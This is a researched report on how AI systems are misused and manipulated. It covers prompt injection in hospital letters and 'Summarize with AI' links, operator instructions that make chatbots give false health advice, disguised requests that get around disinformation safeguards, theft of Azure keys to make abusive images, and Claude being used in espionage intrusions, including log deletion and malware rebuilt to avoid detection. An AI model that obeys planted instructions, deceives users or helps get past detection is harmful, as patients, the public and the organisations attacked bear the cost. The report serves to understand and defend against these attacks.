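Companies often rely on a person to catch a model's errors. The strongest evidence against relying on this is *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment in which 225 physicians used an AI assistant to make decisions about anonymised cases in neurocritical care, their own field. Each physician unknowingly used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards the correct choice and the other to steer them towards a harmful one.

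Across 2,485 decisions, physicians made the harmful choice 2% of the time with the helpful assistant and 49% with the hostile one, while correct choices fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians in the experiment said they suspected systematic steering.

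This is the only evidence from the three settings that people changed their decisions, but the experiment skipped the earlier steps. The researchers gave the model its hostile instructions directly, which is more reliable than planting a note in a file and hoping that the model follows it. The model could also apply pressure throughout a conversation. In a hospital, a colleague or pharmacist might have stepped in before the patient received the treatment. The experiment does show that a doctor's right to overrule the assistant offers little protection if the doctor has no reason to suspect the assistant.

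Whether a reviewer catches a manipulated answer also depends on what the reviewer can see. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in hospital discharge letters to make the open model Gemma-3-27B leave out the patient's illnesses. In one example, the normal summary named a kidney cancer, while the manipulated one offered only general reassurance. Two physicians who judged a sample of the answers flagged almost none of those with missing diagnoses.

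The physicians saw only the model's answers. A doctor who also had the original letter could have noticed that the summary left out the cancer, but summaries are meant to save doctors from reading the letter. The physicians did much better when instructions hidden in medical images made the model recommend a particular drug, flagging 87% of the answers in one version of that attack and 74% in the other. Omissions are harder to catch because the answer contains nothing odd for the reader to question.

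Hauke and colleagues got better results by translating the model's internal activity into words and having another model judge the translation. For the discharge letters, this method detected 98% and 90% of two versions of the omission attack, compared with 4% and 2% when the same judge read the answers. But it caught only 14% of the most discreet drug recommendations. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a company renting a hosted model does not normally have, so the provider would have to run the check.

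People make similar mistakes when the AI is merely wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had answered correctly before seeing incorrect AI advice kept their answer 64.6% of the time. They did so 92% of the time when the advice had no citation, but 35% of the time when it had a supporting one. This is worrying given the invented studies in the JAMA experiment. However, citations also made physicians much more likely to accept correct advice, so removing them would have a drawback.

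A cheaper measure is to ask doctors to record a provisional decision before they see the AI's suggestion, although this gives up some of the time the assistant was meant to save. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. Patients using a chatbot at home have less medical knowledge to check its advice against. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes a study of 300 people in which participants who did not know the source of the advice rated AI answers as more trustworthy than doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong.

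Utah's prescription pilot relies on human review mainly at the start. According to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, physicians review the first 250 cases, after which the system should begin making renewal decisions without direct human oversight. That review can catch mistakes the system makes regularly, but not an attack that begins after those 250 cases. The ban on renewing controlled substances would still apply during such an attack.

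## Misinformation: chatbots made to give false or slanted answers

The fourth harm in Mindgard's warning is the spread of misinformation. Content filters from Microsoft, Amazon and Google screen for material such as hate and violence, but none has a harm category for false statements. A calm article claiming that sunscreen causes cancer fits none of Azure's four categories, so it could reach readers without anyone bypassing the filter.

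### Tools that compare an answer with its sources

Microsoft announced a separate tool, groundedness detection, alongside the Prompt Shields check for documents. The tool looks for hallucinations, meaning confident output that conflicts with common sense or has no basis in the source data. It flags the parts of an answer that the application's documents do not support.

If a bank's chatbot tells a customer that a savings account pays 5% interest but the bank's help page lists 3%, the comparison should catch the error. It would miss the error if the help page were out of date and also listed 5%, because the answer would match its source. It could also miss an answer that gave the right rate but left out a withdrawal fee, since the documents would support every statement in it. If an application answers general questions without using documents, the tool has nothing to compare the answer with.

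Microsoft classes groundedness, like relevance and fluency, as a measure of quality rather than of risk and safety. This suits a developer who wants accurate answers and needs help finding the model's mistakes. A developer who wanted false answers could leave the groundedness tool off or give it false documents to check answers against.

Models also make mistakes and slant text without any attacker or filter bypass. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes models that changed the position expressed in people's social media posts despite instructions to preserve the meaning.

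### Operators who want false answers

The operator of a chatbot is the company or person who sets it up and writes its standing instructions. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tested whether an operator could make a commercial model give false health advice. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok Beta, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.2-90B Vision.

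The researchers instructed each model to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone, according to The ASCO Post's *Study finds AI chatbots are vulnerable to spreading malicious false health information*. The instructions also asked for invented references to reputable sources (University of South Australia, 2025). The team then asked the chatbots ten health questions. KarmActive's *AI Chatbots Generate 88% False Health Information When Manipulated, New Study Warns* (2025) reports that 88% of the answers were false and that four of the five models gave false answers every time. If all five models gave the same number of answers, 40% of the fifth model's answers were false.

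The researchers put these instructions where any developer would. Because there was no filter category for falsehood, the main barrier was the model's own training, which failed completely in four models. Nobody was hurt, because the researchers asked the questions themselves. In Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025), senior author Ashley Hopkins predicts that malicious actors will inevitably try to exploit such a weakness.

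Some evidence suggests that similar chatbots were already public. RT Magazine's *AI chatbot safeguards fail to stop health disinformation* reports that such chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, a catalogue of customised versions of ChatGPT, produced health disinformation 97% of the time. This part of the study was exploratory, and the percentage does not show how many people used the chatbots or believed them.

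Modi and colleagues conclude that providers need robust screening of outputs. This screening would have to detect false medical claims, which is much harder than recognising abuse. It would also have to be outside the operator's control, because it is meant to stop the operator.

An operator can also slant answers without asking for anything false. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute recreated "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model, and tested it on posts about abortion. Grok was more supportive of pro-life posts than pro-choice ones. The researchers removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". It does not mention abortion, so X may not have intended this effect. No filter blocked the slant here either, because it came from the product's own instructions.

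### Users who ask for disinformation

*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test, by several of the same researchers, of what ordinary users could get from consumer chatbots. Between 27 and 30 November 2025, the researchers sent each of six services 90 requests for disinformation, 30 direct and 60 disguised. The requests covered six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that an alkaline diet cures cancer. The researchers counted an answer as disinformation only if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

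| Service | Model | Disinformation from 30 direct requests | Disinformation from 60 disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot | GPT-5 | 14 | 46 |
| Grok | Grok 4 | 19 | 35 |
| Meta AI | Llama 4 | 14 | 52 |

When a direct request worked, the user did not need to bypass any safeguard. Gemini, however, refused every direct request and then complied with nearly all the disguised ones, so the disguised requests bypassed some safeguard. The researchers could not tell which one, because they saw only the final result and most consumer services combine the model's training with filters on prompts and answers.

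Copilot and ChatGPT ran closely related OpenAI models, yet Copilot produced disinformation 60 times and ChatGPT never did. This suggests that safeguards depend on the product as well as the model, although the two versions were not identical. Safeguards can also get worse. In a 2023 test, Copilot had refused all the direct requests, while ChatGPT and Gemini had complied with some. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have all released newer models since November 2025, so the ranking may have changed again.

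The user in this test knows the text is false, so it misleads someone only if the user publishes it. A chatbot that its operator has set up to give false or slanted answers misleads the person asking the question.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Outsiders can slant an assistant's answers too. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes company websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's own AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt contains an undisclosed instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant has a memory that lasts between conversations, the instruction could affect answers weeks later.

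Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies while reviewing links in email traffic over 60 days. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Developers offer free online tools for making the buttons and market them as a way to get AI assistants to cite a website more often.

Microsoft counted real attempts to influence users, but not how many succeeded. It demonstrated the method with a fictional website, which then appeared in an assistant's memory as a trusted source. This shows that an assistant can store the instruction, but not that its later recommendations change. Microsoft's examples of serious damage, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are hypothetical. Microsoft also says results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no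 longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot.

Whether the buttons have to bypass a filter depends on the assistant. Microsoft says it filters prompts for known injection patterns, so a button aimed at Copilot would have to get past that check. But a filter that scans only documents would miss the button's text, as with the Reprompt links. A user might also reasonably ask an assistant to remember a favourite website, so a filter that blocked every such request would disable a feature people want.

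A more direct remedy is to ask users before saving to memory anything that came from a link. Users can already inspect and delete what Copilot has saved, but this only helps those who think to look.

### How far AI conversations shift opinions

A false answer misleads people only if they believe it. The largest experiments on AI persuasion have measured political opinions, and the results of two from 2026 seem at first to conflict.

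*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy issues, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. Relative to a chat on a neutral topic, AI moved people's agreement with a policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by about 8. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

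*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had shifted by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted their opinions by 21 points.

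Both experiments found that a conversation devoted to persuasion can have a large effect, but both papers give reasons to think such conversations would be hard to bring about outside a study. Hackenburg and colleagues write that it is hard to get people to engage for that long unless they are taking a paid survey. Velez and colleagues argue that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also suggests that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9.

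The covert experiment is the closer match for a slanted assistant that people use every day. It is a weaker guide to health advice or product recommendations, because those users have asked the chatbot for an answer and may have no existing opinion to change.

### Whether people believe false facts

Neither experiment directly tested whether people came to believe falsehoods. Support for an economic policy is a matter of opinion, and true information may change it. But Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' claims, and the number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed unable to tell when they were hearing falsehoods, because their sense that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes an earlier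 study in which the arguments with the most information were the most persuasive but also tended to be less accurate.

The most direct evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. They rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers told the model to promote the theory.

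| Model | Average change in belief | Share of the model's claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to Mindgard's warning. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made no clear difference, because the standard version argued for a conspiracy theory just as readily when instructed to. An operator who wanted to mislead people with that model therefore didn't need a bypass.

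A model can resist such instructions. In most conversations, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory it was told to promote, and its users ended up believing the theory less. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect when promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds, without making it noticeably worse at arguing against them. A dishonest operator would leave that instruction out, so resistance built into the model is the more useful protection.

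GPT-4o still raised belief a little when nearly all its claims were true. Costello and colleagues explain that a model can mislead by selecting suggestive facts and omitting context. A tool that checks each statement against a source would pass many of these arguments, just as it could pass the bank's answer that left out the withdrawal fee.

AI also seems to be good at correcting false beliefs because it presents facts, or what look like facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model that simply provided relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points. It was much less effective when instructed not to use evidence or reasoned argument.

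These experiments involved people who were already unsure, so they do not show that a chatbot could convince a firm sceptic. The participants were also more cautious in public than in private. They were asked to write a social media post about the theory, which was kept hypothetical for ethical reasons. Hearing the case against the theory made them much more willing to share posts opposing it, but hearing the case in favour made them only slightly more willing to share posts supporting it.

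After the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted the model's false claims, and participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But they received the correction straight away, from researchers who knew that the model had misled them. Someone using a health chatbot made to mislead would first have to discover that something was wrong.

People may use a chatbot repeatedly without realising that its answers are false or slanted. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. An assistant that had been wrong every time still persuaded people 48% of the time when they were not told the correct answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figure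 fell to 21%. Jones and colleagues note that people may not get such feedback in many areas of life.

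## Abusive images from stolen Azure OpenAI accounts: the Storm-2139 case

If Microsoft's account is right, the Storm-2139 case involved both a content filter bypass and real victims. As far as is known, EchoLeak involved only a bypass, and the Instagram takeovers involved only victims. Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that allegedly broke into customers' accounts on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. Microsoft says the network used DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make thousands of images that broke Microsoft's rules, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

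Microsoft sued in December 2024, and most of the public evidence comes from its own court filings and statements, which are allegations rather than court findings.

### What an access key is and how thieves get one

A company's software has to show that each request it sends to a hosted model comes from a paying customer. Most Azure services check this by default with an API key, which Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes as a string of 52 random letters and numbers. The software attaches the key to the request, and Microsoft charges the customer's account. The key identifies the account but not the person using it, so a thief with a copy can pose as the customer.

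Nobody could guess such a key, but companies leak their keys by accident. A programmer may write a key into source code and later publish the code. Thieves run programs that search public code for keys. They can also steal keys by breaking into the places where companies store them. Microsoft says at least one defendant had been active on a website known for trading in stolen data.

It is unclear how the group got the keys it used. Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* in January 2025 that the group had exploited credentials "scraped from public websites". But in the complaint it filed the following month, Microsoft states that it does not know precisely how the group obtained all of the keys. Some may have come from public pages and others from break-ins. Leaving a key in public code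 is an avoidable mistake, but even a reasonably careful customer may lose one in a break-in.

For applications in regular use, Microsoft advises customers to replace keys with a sign-in system that gives each user or program its own permissions. Customers who keep using keys should monitor who has them and change them regularly. Keys are less secure but are the default, so customers who never read this advice are likely to use them.

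### Toolmakers, resellers and users

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into three groups. Creators wrote the software, and providers adapted it and supplied it to others, often at several levels of service and price. Users made the images. Buyers also received detailed instructions for producing banned content.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It calls all four "primary developers", but its diagram of the network shows the one in Hong Kong as a creator and the other three as providers. The roles probably overlapped, since Microsoft alleges in its complaint that the defendant in Iran controlled the image tool's source code.

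The complaint also describes a participant in Austria and another in Illinois. Microsoft dropped its claims against the Illinois participant to avoid complicating any future criminal case, but kept the right to bring them again. The remaining seven defendants are unidentified users. Microsoft accuses four of them of making abusive images. The other three used stolen access but apparently made nothing that broke the rules, so they may just have wanted an image generator without paying full price.

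The total number of users is unknown. An email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one reselling service had more than 3,500 users, but several of the emails the lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame each other. Microsoft says some of the network's software also worked with other companies' AI services, and that one defendant had what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

### The break-in came before the filter bypass

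In this case, unauthorised access came before the filter bypass, whereas Mindgard had warned that a bypass could lead to unauthorised access. According to Microsoft, the group stole customers' keys, used them to enter the Azure OpenAI Service, and then got banned requests past the safeguards. The access also helped the group work out how to evade the safeguards. Microsoft does not allege that the bypass let anyone into a customer's files or internal systems.

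The group had to defeat safeguards from both OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI had removed the most explicit images from DALL-E's training data and tried to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people. Microsoft had added its own content filters.

Stolen keys also hid the users' identities. Microsoft offered the Azure OpenAI Service only to eligible customers, who had to give accurate names and contact details, so anyone who made abusive images through their own account would have left a record of who they were. Microsoft also monitors accounts for repeated abuse. If its staff confirm a problem, they email the customer and may eventually suspend the account. When the abuser is using a stolen key, that email goes to the key's owner, and a suspension would cut off the owner's applications.

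The banned images helped expose the theft. In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content, and its investigation showed that the keys were stolen. If the thief had made only harmless images, Microsoft would have had less reason to investigate, although the customer might have noticed the extra charges.

### Who was harmed

| Who | Alleged harm | Did it require a filter bypass? |
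|---|---|---|
| People depicted | Sexual images made without their consent | Yes |
| Customers whose keys were stolen | Paid for the thieves' use of the service | No |
| Microsoft | Investigation costs, unpaid use, damage to its reputation | Only some of the damage to its reputation |
| Microsoft's lawyers | Members of the network posted their personal details online | No |

The harm to the people depicted is probably the most serious, but it is the least documented. Microsoft has not named them, to protect their privacy, and it left the images and prompts out of its filings to keep them from spreading further. These are good reasons, but as a result outsiders cannot tell how many people were depicted or how widely the images circulated. The figure of "thousands" is not a count of victims, because it covers all the harmful images, including sexual content that may not have shown a real person.

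Microsoft writes of the "serious and lasting impacts" of abusive imagery but does not describe what happened to any individual. Some of those depicted may not know the images exist. A sexual image can humiliate the person in it even if everyone who sees it knows that a model made it, whereas a chatbot's false answer has to deceive someone to do harm.

The customers included several US companies, some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft alleges that the group used up money in the customers' accounts, but does not say how much they lost or whether it refunded them. It also gives no total for its own losses, saying only that months of work by staff and outside lawyers cost "well over" $5,000, the minimum loss required for one of its legal claims.

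### What Microsoft alleges and what the court has decided

The amended complaint makes seven claims:

- **Computer fraud.** The defendants used Microsoft's computers without authorisation.
- **Circumvention.** They got around the technical measures protecting Microsoft's copyrighted software.
- **Trafficking in circumvention tools.** They supplied others with the means to do the same.
- **False designation of origin.** Some images carried metadata that named Microsoft as their source, which could mislead people about its involvement.
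- **Racketeering.** The toolmakers, resellers and users worked together as a criminal enterprise that committed fraud.
- **Trespass to chattels.** They interfered with Microsoft's property, in this case its computers.
- **Tortious interference.** They disrupted Microsoft's contracts with its customers.

For the two circumvention claims, Microsoft can ask for $200 to $2,500 per violation instead of proving its actual losses. It alleges at least 2,500 violations under each claim, which would come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim. It also wants triple damages for racketeering and any profits the defendants made.

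All seven claims concern wrongs to Microsoft, so any damages would go to the company. The people depicted in the images are not parties to the case and would have to sue separately.

Microsoft first filed the case under seal, so the documents were not public, according to the law firm Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). It then obtained a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed it to seize a website that the network relied on. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that the court also let Microsoft start gathering evidence early. A court can grant such provisional orders before hearing the defendants' side, and they do not establish that the defendants did what Microsoft alleges.

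After the seizure, members of the network turned on each other, which Microsoft took as a sign that legal action deters such groups. In *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the lawsuit a positive move but was "not sure this will matter in the end".

There is little public sign of progress since then. Law360's page tracking the case, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, lists no news coverage after January 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations up to June 2026, reports the seizure but no judgment, settlement or arrest. The list includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from other cases, so Microsoft would probably have added any similar result in this one. In February 2025, Microsoft said it was preparing to refer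 members of the network to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

### The wider trade in stolen access

Security companies call this kind of theft LLMjacking or token jacking. In 2026 Unit 42 reported a growing number of cases, including some in which thieves used a stolen key in a reselling service within minutes. The victims' charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. A reseller can generate tens of millions of requests a day. Many AI providers set no usage limit by default and send bills only periodically, so a customer may learn of the theft too late. Unit 42 says that victims have very little chance of getting the money back and that the charges could bankrupt a small business.

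Okta, which sells login software, lists three recent losses in *Signing in without actually signing in*: nearly $1 million at one organisation, $600,000 in credits at a company that tests AI, and a $25,000 bill for a software architect. The largest could be a case Unit 42 handled, so adding Okta's figures to Unit 42's could count it twice.

Some resellers operate much like ordinary online shops. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a supply chain in which criminals look for poorly protected AI systems, check that they can access them and sell that access. According to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, the operation's shop offered more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the official price and accepted PayPal.

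But cheap access isn't always stolen. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a reseller with nearly 900 active users that got its supply by hoarding the $100 credits Amazon gives new cloud customers. Truesec, a security company, cites research that found almost 33,000 internet addresses running software for reselling AI access, though that count doesn't show how many of the operators used stolen keys.

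Many of the buyers are developers looking for a discount, according to Unit 42. They have no need to bypass a content filter, but other buyers want the access for worse purposes, including attacks on other organisations. The usual harm from a stolen key is therefore a large bill, and abusive images like Storm-2139's are less typical. These figures come mostly from companies that sell protection against such theft, and they describe individual cases, not how often keys are stolen or what the thefts cost in total.

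### Better-protected keys or a stronger filter?

Only protecting the keys would have helped the customers, because even a perfect filter would have let the three users who made permissible images continue at the customers' expense. Unit 42 recommends spending limits, alerts for unusual use, and credentials that expire quickly. A spending limit caps the loss after a theft, however the thief got the key.

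Unit 42 also recommends a gateway, a central server that handles all of a company's requests to AI models, so that developers don't each need a copy of the keys. Its parent company sells one. A gateway reduces the number of places a key can leak from, but it also keeps many keys together. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers breaking into exposed gateways to collect credentials.

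Either measure would have helped the people depicted. There is some evidence for protecting the keys, because Microsoft says the group would have kept using the stolen credentials after September 2024 if the company had not cancelled and replaced them. But Microsoft expects the defendants to start again if they get more keys. They could also switch to another provider, or run an image model on their own computers without a provider's filter.

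A stronger filter would block an abusive image whether the request came from a thief or a paying customer. It would work only on Microsoft's service, though, and a determined group could keep looking for a way past it. Stolen keys make that search easier because the customer pays for every failed attempt and the group doesn't risk its own account, so protecting keys also makes the filter harder to bypass.

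In this case, stopping the theft would probably have prevented more harm than better filtering, because every group of victims was affected by what people did with the stolen keys. For abusive images in general, the filter matters more, since many people who might try to make them have their own accounts. Masada writes that after Microsoft discovered the abuse, it revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards, so the case cannot show how well the new filters would have worked against a group that still had its keys.

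## Break-ins carried out with the help of hosted models

The Storm-2139 network allegedly broke into customers' accounts to gain access to a model. Other attackers use hosted models to break into organisations whose own systems may contain no AI. These attackers are the provider's customers, or pose as customers, and the provider has to notice that they are using its service to commit a crime against someone else.

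To prevent such break-ins, a provider can train the model to refuse, run separate classifiers on prompts and answers, as Azure does, or monitor accounts over days or weeks and ban customers who break the rules. Monitoring usually works only after some of the abuse has happened, but it can draw on much more evidence than a refusal or classifier decision based on a single exchange.

### A suspected Chinese campaign against about 30 organisations

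Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. A group that the company believes to be Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

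The human operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, collected login details and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It also kept records so an operator could resume the work later or hand it to someone else. The operators approved the main steps, such as starting a break-in, using stolen credentials and deciding which data to keep.

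Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The figure is rough because Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of requests and did not define a unit of work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The group took user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data. Anthropic does not name the victims or say how much data they lost, and no named victim has made a public statement to compare with Anthropic's account. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

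Claude also invented results. Its output included credentials that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check it. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group got past Claude's trained refusals, but the attack went on long enough for Anthropic to detect it in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them and notified the authorities and affected organisations. The bans cut off the group's known access to Claude but may not have ended the espionage, because banning an account does not remove an intruder from a network. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams.

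### The Mexican government intrusions

The intrusions into Mexican government bodies are better documented because the attacker left evidence publicly accessible. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found it while looking for traces of recent attacks, and it included long conversations with Claude, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

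Gambit said in February 2026 that the attacker had breached:

- the federal tax authority (SAT)
- the national electoral institute (INE)
- the state governments of Mexico, Jalisco, Michoacán and Tamaulipas
- Mexico City's civil registry
- Monterrey's water utility

Later accounts put the total at nine bodies and date the campaign from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) attributes the campaign to one operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group.

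Gambit first estimated that the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, civil registry files and government employees' credentials. The headline figure was 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records cannot each represent a different living person. They may include companies, people who have died and duplicates. Gambit later told Live Science that the attacker had also taken 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million records of property owners. Nobody has publicly established what the attacker did with the data.

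In the recovered material, Check Point Research counts 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands executed by the AI, about five per prompt. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*, based partly on a badly secured server the attacker had used, describes Claude searching files for passwords, writing scripts for particular tasks and copying databases. The attacker supervised Claude closely and interrupted whenever it went in the wrong direction. Claude had much less autonomy here than in the Chinese campaign, as Anthropic described it.

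The attacker also used OpenAI's models, but accounts conflict over what they did. Gambit said ChatGPT had advised on how to move through the networks and how likely the operation was to be detected. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attempts to break its rules. OpenAI may have been referring only to requests it had recognised as violations. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* says the GPT models mostly processed collected data and wrote structured reports in Spanish, which might not have looked like hacking.

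Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, helped Gambit analyse the attack on the Monterrey utility. The attacker had shown no interest in or knowledge of industrial equipment. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server connected to the systems that monitor and control the utility's infrastructure, and identified it as a valuable target. It tried to guess the password but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

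### What the Mexican authorities said

SAT and INE, the two most important alleged victims, denied that anyone had broken in. SAT said it had examined its system logs and found no illegitimate access or unusual behaviour, according to N+'s *SAT Rechaza Ciberataque Con IA*. INE also reported no breach and objected that nobody had published verifiable technical evidence, according to IT Masters Mag's *SAT e INE niegan hackeo masivo vía Claude de Anthropic*. Jalisco's government said only federal networks had been affected, which is hard to reconcile with the federal bodies' denials.

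INE's objection was reasonable when INE raised it in February, because Gambit did not publish its technical report until April. Trend Micro has since concluded from its own evidence that the attacker compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December and 4 January. It does not name the six, so its findings support Gambit's account of the campaign but do not show that INE or SAT was among the victims.

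SAT's clean logs are also weaker evidence than they seem. Claims Journal reports that the attacker asked Claude to delete logs, which Claude called a red flag. Someone using a real employee's credentials might also have looked like a legitimate user. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) reports that Mexico's anticorruption ministry has opened inquiries into whether the data came from an outside intrusion or from staff misusing their access. The public record therefore strongly supports the claim that a series of AI-assisted break-ins took place, but not every name or number on Gambit's list.

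### A Russian espionage group in 2026

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 report on abuse it had stopped since December 2025, describes a more recent case involving a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. Anthropic links the group to the hackers known publicly as Midnight Blizzard.

The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took email from at least eight of them, including a national prosecutor's office, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also tampered with hotel guest Wi-Fi to reach people with ties to Ukraine.

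Claude helped at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group's AI agents also checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Defenders normally slow an attacker down by learning to recognise its tools. Anthropic argues that a group able to rebuild its tools automatically could, "at least in theory", recover faster than defenders can respond.

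Anthropic published technical traces of this group's activity and notes that Microsoft had described the hotel method in its own July 2026 report. This makes the case easier to check than the Chinese one, but Microsoft's description of the method does not confirm how much of the work Claude did. The Mexican logs remain the better evidence of the model's role. Anthropic does not name the victims or explain how it discovered the group.

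### Which safeguards failed?

| | Suspected Chinese group | Mexican intrusions | Suspected Russian group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Failed | Often worked, but eventually failed | Failed at least in part; no refusals described |
| Separate classifiers | Role not described; Anthropic improved them afterwards | Role not described | Role not described |
| Account monitoring | Detected the group after some break-ins had succeeded | Gambit found the evidence first, as far as is known | Not explained |
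| Provider's response | Banned accounts | Anthropic and OpenAI banned accounts | Anthropic says it disrupted the activity |

The attackers clearly got past the models' training. The accounts don't show whether they also got past a separate content filter, the kind of failure Mindgard warned about, because none describes what a classifier did with a particular request. Anthropic told reporters that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes "probes" that can disrupt misuse, but the Mexican attacks cannot show how well those probes work.

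Refusals slowed the attacker in Mexico but did not end the attack. According to Trend Micro, Claude frequently refused when a request identified the target as a government body, and Anthropic said that refusals continued after the campaign had begun. A refusal stops only one request, and the user can keep trying while the account stays open.

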